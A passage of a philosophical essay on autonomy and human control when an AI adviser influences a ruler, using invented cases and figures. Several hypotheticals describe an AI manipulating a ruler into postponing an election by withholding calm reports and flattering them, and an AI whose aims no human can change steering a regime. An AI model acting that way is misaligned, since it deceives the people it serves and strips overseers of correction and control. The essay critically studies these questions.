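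The mathematics alone also can't identify harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she has more energy and wants the nudges to continue. Her case has the same structure and numbers as Bob's, yet one could easily approve of what the AI does to Diana and object to what it does to Bob. *Constructive Alignment*, which builds on this work, proposes that designers regulate how people's preferences change over time, for instance by keeping the changes grounded in evidence and free of manipulation, instead of picking one moment's preferences to satisfy. That seems right, but designers would still have to decide what counts as manipulation, which is the question the tests of the ruler's history and judgement are meant to answer.

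### How much each party's aims matter

An assessor can still estimate whose aims decided the outcome by changing one party's aim while holding the other's fixed. The invented figures below give the chance of postponement for each combination of the ruler's position at the start of the year, for or against, and the AI's. The real danger in the provinces is the same in every row.

| Ruler's initial aim | AI's aim | Chance with the steered ruler | Chance with the persuaded ruler |
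|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| For | Against | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Against | For | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Against | Against | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With the steered ruler, changing the AI's aim from against to for raises the chance by 0.65 if the ruler began in favour (0.95 − 0.30) and by 0.75 if they began opposed (0.85 − 0.10), an average of 0.70. Changing the ruler's initial aim in the same way raises the chance by 0.10 if the AI is in favour and by 0.20 if it is opposed, an average of 0.15. With the persuaded ruler, the same calculation gives average increases of 0.20 for the AI's aim and 0.60 for the ruler's initial aim.

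On the day of the signature, an assessor who looked only at present wishes would see no difference between these rulers, because both want the postponement and the AI helps both carry it out. The assessor would see the difference by looking at what each wanted before the AI began to influence them.

Although the ruler's aims matter more on average, the AI may well have made the difference to the persuaded ruler's decree. This ruler began the year opposed to postponement while the AI favoured it. The chance of postponement was 0.30, and it happened. If the AI had also been opposed, the chance would have been 0.10. Assuming that the AI's support never makes postponement less likely, about two in three rulers who signed in these circumstances would not have signed if the AI had opposed it. Human control concerns a regime's major decisions as a whole, so an assessor should look for a pattern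 across many of them.

A ruler can score low for a good reason, since one who follows the evidence will often reach the same decision whatever they wanted at the start. A ruler who never listened to anybody would score 1. To tell learning from steering, the assessor should also vary the danger in the provinces. If the danger makes a large difference and the AI's aim makes a small one, the ruler is probably learning. For the steered ruler, changing the AI's aim moved the chance by 0.70 while the danger stayed the same, which is much harder to explain as learning. The assessor should vary the ruler's deeper aims too. A ruler might drop their opposition to postponement because they care about lives in the provinces, in which case a ruler who cared less about them would have kept to the original date.

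A bigger problem is that nobody observes most of these figures. The ruler starts the year with one aim, the AI has one aim, and the government either holds the election on time or doesn't, so three of the four rows describe situations that never happen. An investigator could collect fifty decisions on which the ruler and the AI initially disagreed and count how often each prevailed. But that count could mislead if the AI pressed its case only where it expected to succeed, or if the ruler gave way on matters they didn't care about. The investigator could also give a copy of the AI the opposite aim and the same reports, then see which reports it put first. This would show how the briefings would have changed, but not how the ruler would have reacted to them.

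The choice of baseline also matters. The table compares an AI that favours postponement with one that opposes it. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, and acknowledge that this is hard to specify in practice. In a government that has used AI summaries for years, doing nothing might mean handing the ruler an unsorted pile of reports, or bringing back the officials who used to sort them. The ruler might have reached a different view in each case.

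### A human favourite

Now suppose the steered ruler had a human favourite, an aide on whom the ruler relies far more than on anyone else, who selected the reports and praised the ruler just as the AI did. The ruler would have the same experiences and form the same conviction. The figures could also be the same, with the favourite's aim shifting the chance of postponement by 0.70 and the ruler's aim shifting it by 0.15.

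The ruler's autonomy is probably impaired to the same degree by the favourite and the AI, since in each case the ruler read the same pages, heard the same compliments and knew equally little about their purpose. But with the favourite, a human still controls the regime, provided that the favourite's aims also determine its other major decisions and the favourite can correct those decisions. If the favourite has second thoughts in June, the calm reports start to arrive and the election may go ahead. If no human set the AI's aims or can change them, no human has that control. Humans also remain in control when ministers dictate laws to a president, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, although that president at least knows who is giving the orders.

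Whether the manipulator is human matters even if the AI is kinder than the favourite, because people can benefit from decisions they don't control. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and takes over people's decisions because it makes them better. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for someone who cannot make decisions in their own interests. Krook thinks no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. Many people would dispute that, but they can still accept that the person under guardianship doesn't control the guardian, however well the guardian treats them. The AI's decisions would likewise depend on what is good for humans, not on what any human decided.

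Calling a regime human-controlled is therefore not praise. People in the provinces might do better under a benevolent AI than under a vindictive favourite. Whether a human is in control matters partly because it affects what those people can do next. If a favourite is in control, parliament can question them, a court can try them, and a friend may be able to change their mind.

The favourite may also have less control than they appear to. An aide who gets their way only on elections doesn't control the regime. And if the favourite's own fear of fighting came from an AI's summaries, the assessor has to repeat the inquiry for the favourite.

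### When a developer or official sets the AI's aims

The steered ruler's AI may have been following someone else's instructions. Suppose an official in the ruler's office can secretly instruct it to favour or oppose postponement. If it always complies, the official is in the same position as the favourite, and changing the instruction changes the chance of postponement by 0.70. If it complies nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite, this effect is (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.70, or 0.56. If it complies only six times out of ten, the effect falls to 0.14, slightly below the ruler's own 0.15. The official may still believe they are running the country, but the outcome would depend mainly on something other than their instructions.

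Developers are usually further from the decision. If an AI trained to earn good ratings learned to praise firmness, the postponement would have a human cause, but the people at the company that trained it might have had no view about regional elections. In that case, the decree would not depend on their aims in the relevant sense. If the staff noticed the pattern, could correct it, and left it alone because they liked the result, the outcome would from then on depend partly on what they wanted.

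Humans must also keep the power to correct the AI. A developer who set its aims ten years ago and has since died helped shape the government's decisions but doesn't control them. A constitution can also preserve the aims of dead people, but living people can usually amend it. If nobody alive can change the AI's aims, humans don't control the regime, even if every decision follows from what the developer wanted.

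Baum and colleagues describe how someone could control an AI without watching each action. The person in charge first writes a "normative agenda" that states the AI's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to a human. Afterwards the person inspects what the AI did and revises the agenda. A government's agenda might require the AI to pass on every report that contradicts its own recommendation, and forbid it to praise the ruler for leaning either way. Baum and colleagues recognise that without a mechanism to make the AI follow it, an agenda is only a statement of intent. The inspection also has to be independent, because an official who relied on the AI's account of its own conduct would be as dependent on the AI as the ruler is.

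Control by a developer or official can meet the definition of human control and still be alarming. The person in control might be an engineer at a foreign company or an official who deceived the ruler, and in either case a court might have good grounds to annul the decree. Several people may also share control. The ruler might decide on taxes, the official on elections, and the company on which subjects the AI will discuss. Such a regime is human-controlled if these people together can correct its major decisions, but each may wrongly assume that one of the others can. An assessor could check by having each of them order a small change to the AI's briefings and seeing whether the next morning's briefing changes.

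## Reaching a verdict when the accounts disagree

Applying all the tests to the five rulers would give the results below. "Own" means that the decision to sign counts as the ruler's. "Contested" means that accounts of the same kind disagree, or that one account allows two readings. "Open" means that the description of the case leaves out a fact the test needs. The last column covers only this decree, and an inquiry would have to look at many more decisions before classifying the regime.

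| Ruler | Endorsement | Disclosure | Bypassing and responsiveness | Relational | Human control of the decree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | Own | Own | Own | Own | Yes |
| Steered | Own | Not own | Contested | Contested | Open: who can change the AI's aims? |
| Remade | Own | Contested | Contested | Contested | Open: who can change the AI's aims? |
| Dependent | Own | Own | Own | Contested | Open: who can revoke the decree without the AI? |
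| Consenting | Own | Own | Own | Contested | Yes |

### The rulers who divide the accounts

The verdict on the remade ruler depends first on whether the history of a conviction matters. If Frankfurt is right that it doesn't, the ruler's wholehearted approval is enough to make the decisions their own, whatever we discover about the AI. If history does matter, most of the remaining disagreement is about the order in which the ruler changed and whether they can change back.

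The order of the changes matters because of an objection Paul Benson made to Christman. As Stoljar reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benson argued that some norms are so deeply ingrained that a person would not have resisted them even if she had noticed herself acquiring them, so she passes Christman's original test. In the case as described, the remade ruler came to fear fighting while they still wanted to hear both sides of a question, and they would have resisted the fear had they noticed it developing. But suppose the AI had changed the ruler's standards first, and raised the alarm about the provinces only after the ruler had stopped wanting balanced advice. The ruler could then have watched the fear develop, approved of it, and passed the test. Dated minutes might show which change came first.

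An aide could test whether the ruler can still give up the new standards by giving the ruler calm reports for several weeks and seeing whether any report makes a difference. If none does, both Mele's account and Fischer and Ravizza's count against the ruler.

In a review of Suzy Killmister's *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, Mitchell-Yellin suggests another way to exclude manipulated values. Valuing something may involve responding emotionally over time to how it fares, in which case a hypnotist could not instil a value overnight. On this view, Mele's brainwashed philosopher Beth would not yet value long hours on her first evening at the office. This helps less with the remade ruler, who may have lived by the new standards for months before signing.

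Whether the dependent ruler is autonomous depends on whether autonomy includes power over one's circumstances, as Oshana holds and Christman denies. Rubel and colleagues point out that the two still agree about many people. Both hold that a woman raised to be subservient lacks autonomy, Oshana because of her circumstances and Christman because she would probably feel alienated if she reflected on her values. Rubel and colleagues decline to choose between the accounts, since both support much the same moral claims. An inquiry can often avoid choosing too. Its members have reason to recommend reopening the analysis offices whether they think the ruler already lacks autonomy or only that the AI could slant the ruler's next conviction unnoticed.

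The disputed verdicts on the steered ruler depend on whether the AI's choice of reports was part of the ruler's decision process, and on whether a slanted selection of true reports counts as misinformation. An assessor who answers yes to both will conclude that the decision was not the ruler's own on Fischer and Ravizza's account and on Oshana's, but not on Westlund's. The open question about the consenting ruler is whether they still think they owe voters an explanation for the broken promise.

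### From the ruler to the regime

None of these accounts can establish human control by itself. If the ruler endorses the conviction, the decree matches what one human now wants, but the AI may have produced that desire. If the ruler would keep the conviction after learning the AI's methods, not knowing them probably made no difference to the outcome. If the ruler would reject it, they could have stopped the decree but did not know why they should.

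Responsiveness is better evidence of control, at least if the test covers which information the AI lets through to the ruler, because it shows that news from the provinces could still have changed the decision. Oshana's account comes closest to the control test, because a ruler who can get information and have orders carried out without the AI can also correct what the government does. But all these accounts are about the ruler, and the humans who control a regime may be other people.

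Even if the ruler is autonomous, it doesn't follow that humans control the regime. Suppose nobody can change an AI adviser's aims, and that it and the ruler initially disagree about sixty major decisions over five years. Each time, the AI works on the ruler as it did on the remade ruler, and in fifty-seven cases the ruler comes to agree and signs wholeheartedly. On an endorsement account, those fifty-seven decisions are the ruler's own. But what the AI favoured would predict the government's policy much better than what the ruler wanted beforehand.

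The AI also determined whether the ruler would want to revoke any of these decrees, so the ruler's freedom to revoke them does not support the inference. The inference fails even for a persuaded ruler who passes every test, because that ruler may have decided about the election and left forty other major decisions to systems that nobody in the government can overrule.

It is equally mistaken to conclude that the AI controls the regime because the ruler is not autonomous. An official who gives the steered ruler's AI new instructions every week may be in control. Or nobody may be setting its instructions, but a constitutional court may read the governors' reports for itself and annul the decree four months before polling day. If courts and parliament regularly block such measures, humans still have a good deal of control even though the ruler has little.

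A ruler can also lose autonomy without anyone else gaining control. Suppose a ruler wants to hold the election and their AI advises holding it, but terror of losing drives them to postpone it. This ruler fails the endorsement test, even though the AI didn't decide the matter.

### What the judgement is for

Some of the disagreement matters less once people know what they need the verdict for. *Regimes of Autonomy* (2014) compares being autonomous to being able to drive, because each is a status that people claim, contest and attribute to one another. It argues that debates about the criteria for autonomy are best understood as being about rival packages of thresholds, entitlements and institutions, rather than about what autonomy is at its core. Christman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more modestly suggests that one guide to judging an account of autonomy, though not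 a strict test, is whether it connects properly to judgements about responsibility, political standing and paternalism.

A reasons-responsive account is the natural choice for judging blame, since Fischer and Ravizza developed theirs to explain responsibility. But a decision can be someone's own without being their fault. Buss and Westlund observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a person who does wrong out of perfectly reasonable ignorance may not be to blame, although she is still the one who decided. This might be true of the steered ruler if the AI had been accurate for years and every official vouched for its summaries. If the interior minister had twice complained that the summaries looked one-sided, the ruler would at least be to blame for not asking to see what they left out.

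Officials who receive the decree have to decide whether to treat it as authoritative. Its authority comes from the ruler's office, so the threshold for autonomy should be low here. It is probably enough that the ruler understood the decree, could have refused to sign it, and acted without coercion. A higher threshold would let any general who disliked an order investigate how the ruler came to believe in it. The drawback of a low threshold is that people in the provinces may have to live under an order that an AI steered the ruler into giving. A court or parliament could reduce that harm by suspending the decree, under rules fixed in advance, until the ruler has reconsidered it with all the reports.

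Catriona Mackenzie, in her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), gives a similar reply to people who fear that a demanding account of autonomy will license paternalism. She argues that if social conditions impair someone's capacity to govern herself, that is a reason to reform those conditions and support her, but it doesn't follow that others may interfere with her choices. But a ruler's choices also bind millions of other people, so a court may have grounds to annul a decree to protect them, whether or not it considers the ruler autonomous.

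Classifying the regime hardly requires a theory of autonomy. A political scientist comparing many governments would learn more by finding out who can change each AI's aims and how often courts reverse decisions the AI influenced than by asking whether each ruler endorses their convictions. The ruler's history is still useful as evidence of whose aims prevailed.

Choosing an account by its purpose is open to abuse, because members of an inquiry who want to excuse a ruler could pick whichever account does so. They should name the purpose and the account before they open the logs. They could also apply the same account to an earlier ruler who relied on a human chief of staff, and see whether they would accept the result.

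### Rulers who make themselves dependent

Suppose the dependent ruler personally closed the analysis offices to save money, after the head of the civil service warned in writing that nobody would then be able to check the AI. Blaming the ruler for the original postponement raises no special difficulty, because they decided on it with independent advice. But a year later, the AI withholds reports that both provinces are calm, and the ruler, who now has no way to discover what is missing, extends the postponement.

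Oshana's verdict is the same even if the ruler chose the dependence. She takes the same view of someone who joins a monastic order that controls every part of their life, even if joining it fits their deepest values. Investigators concerned with blame don't need to decide whether she is right. They can trace blame for the extension back to the closure of the offices, when the ruler was well informed and free to do otherwise.

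How much blame carries over depends on what the ruler could foresee. Here the warning described almost exactly what later happened, so the ruler is to blame for the extension as well as the closure. If the civil servant had warned only that the software might fail for a few days, the ruler would be to blame for ignoring that risk, but much less for acting on slanted briefings.

The ruler's reasons for closing the offices matter too. Marilyn Friedman, whose view Stoljar describes, allows that someone may knowingly risk their own future autonomy because they rank other values above it. A ruler might offer this excuse if an invasion had left no money for analysts. But the excuse is weaker for a ruler than for a private person, who mainly risks their own self-government. The ruler also gives up a safeguard the whole country relies on, and would need to show that they had considered the risk to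 everyone else. A ruler who inherited the dependence and has been trying to end it deserves much less blame.

### Dimensions and degrees of autonomy

Mackenzie thinks philosophers often talk at cross-purposes because they treat autonomy as a single thing with one set of necessary and sufficient conditions. She divides it into three dimensions, self-determination, self-governance and self-authorization, each with its own conditions. Self-governance requires competence and authentic motives. Self-authorization requires a sense of being accountable for one's reasons, appropriate self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem, and recognition from other people.

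People can meet any of these conditions to a greater or lesser degree. Mackenzie considers Oshana's position too strong because some people are clearly self-governing despite severe constraints. Separating the dimensions lets her hold that these people are self-governing even though the constraints reduce their self-determination.

Mackenzie also holds that the dimensions affect one another. For now, the dependent ruler does badly only on self-determination, but years without independent staff could damage their competence too. The remade ruler has plenty of opportunities and self-esteem, but does badly on accountability and perhaps on authenticity.

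Killmister's theory has four dimensions, three for local autonomy and one for global autonomy. According to Mitchell-Yellin, it implies that a wholly deferential wife has high local autonomy but much less global autonomy, and that she can increase either only by reducing the other. The remade ruler could face a similar trade-off. If they began to question their new standards, they would become less wholehearted about the decree but regain some of their wider ability to govern themselves. However, the theory can't establish that a thoroughly manipulated person is not autonomous. Killmister accepts this and argues that rival theories can't either.

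Autonomy can come in degrees even if it has only one dimension. In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett proposes that people are autonomous simply to the extent that it is hard for others to impose their will on them. If a company could change what the AI reports, the ruler who depends on it would have little autonomy by this measure, and would gain some with each independent official they hired.

Critics can fairly object that all this postpones the verdict. A court must uphold the decree or annul it, and it can't decide which from a set of scores. Mackenzie answers two related objections, though neither answer helps a court combine the scores. Some critics insist that a single idea must underlie the dimensions, and she replies that many social concepts resist tidy definition. Others would drop the word "autonomy" and discuss the dimensions separately, and she replies that the concept plays an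 important role in many social practices.

Her remarks on thresholds are more useful. She suggests that for democratic citizenship it might be important to require extensive opportunities but only a low level of self-governance, while in medical decisions self-governance and self-authorization may matter most. A court that knows what its verdict is for could similarly set a threshold on each relevant dimension and then reach a yes or no. Much of the original disagreement would return when the court had to defend those thresholds, but the judges would be arguing about something fairly specific, such as how accountable a ruler must be before their orders count.

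Mitchell-Yellin reports that many philosophers would rather drop the concept of autonomy and ask directly about things like responsibility and respect. An inquiry could answer many of its questions this way, since it can discuss blame, legal authority and control of the regime without mentioning autonomy. But a historian who wanted to know whose conviction lay behind the decree would still need one of the accounts of autonomy.

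### What a finding should state

A finding that only calls a ruler autonomous or manipulated is of little use to readers who prefer a different account. The inquiry should also state which account it used and why, which facts it relied on, which facts are missing, and what evidence would reverse its conclusion. Those readers can then apply their own account to the same facts. If the members of an inquiry can't think of any evidence that would change their minds, they may have assumed their conclusion.

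A finding on the steered ruler, with invented details, might read:

> Parliament asked whether it should treat the postponement as the ruler's own choice or require the ruler to decide again. The inquiry finds that the conviction behind the decree was not the ruler's own, and recommends that the ruler read all the reports and decide again. It used Christman's later test, under which a conviction is not a person's own if they would disown it on learning how it developed, because this test shows whether the ruler's support depends on not knowing what the AI did. Minutes from January show that the ruler intended to hold the election on time. From February to November, the AI received 312 reports from the two provinces and passed on none of the 205 that described calm conditions. It praised the ruler on 41 of the 47 occasions when they leaned towards postponement, and on 2 of the 38 when they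 leaned the other way. The ruler knew that the AI summarised reports but not how it chose them. The inquiry explained the selection without revealing what the missing reports contained, and in three interviews over the following month the ruler said that they could no longer rely on their belief about the fighting. The inquiry does not know who set the AI's aims, whether anyone intended this pattern, or what the ruler would have decided with all the reports, and it has no record of the ruler's private conversations with the interior minister in September and October. It would reverse its finding if letters or minutes showed that the ruler had settled on postponement before the AI's briefings began, or had read the calm reports elsewhere and rejected them before signing. If the ruler now reads everything and chooses postponement again, that will be a new decision and will not change this finding.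 On an endorsement account, the original decision would be the ruler's own, because the ruler wanted this conviction to guide them when they signed. The inquiry makes no finding about the ruler's blame, the decree's legal validity, or whether humans control the regime.
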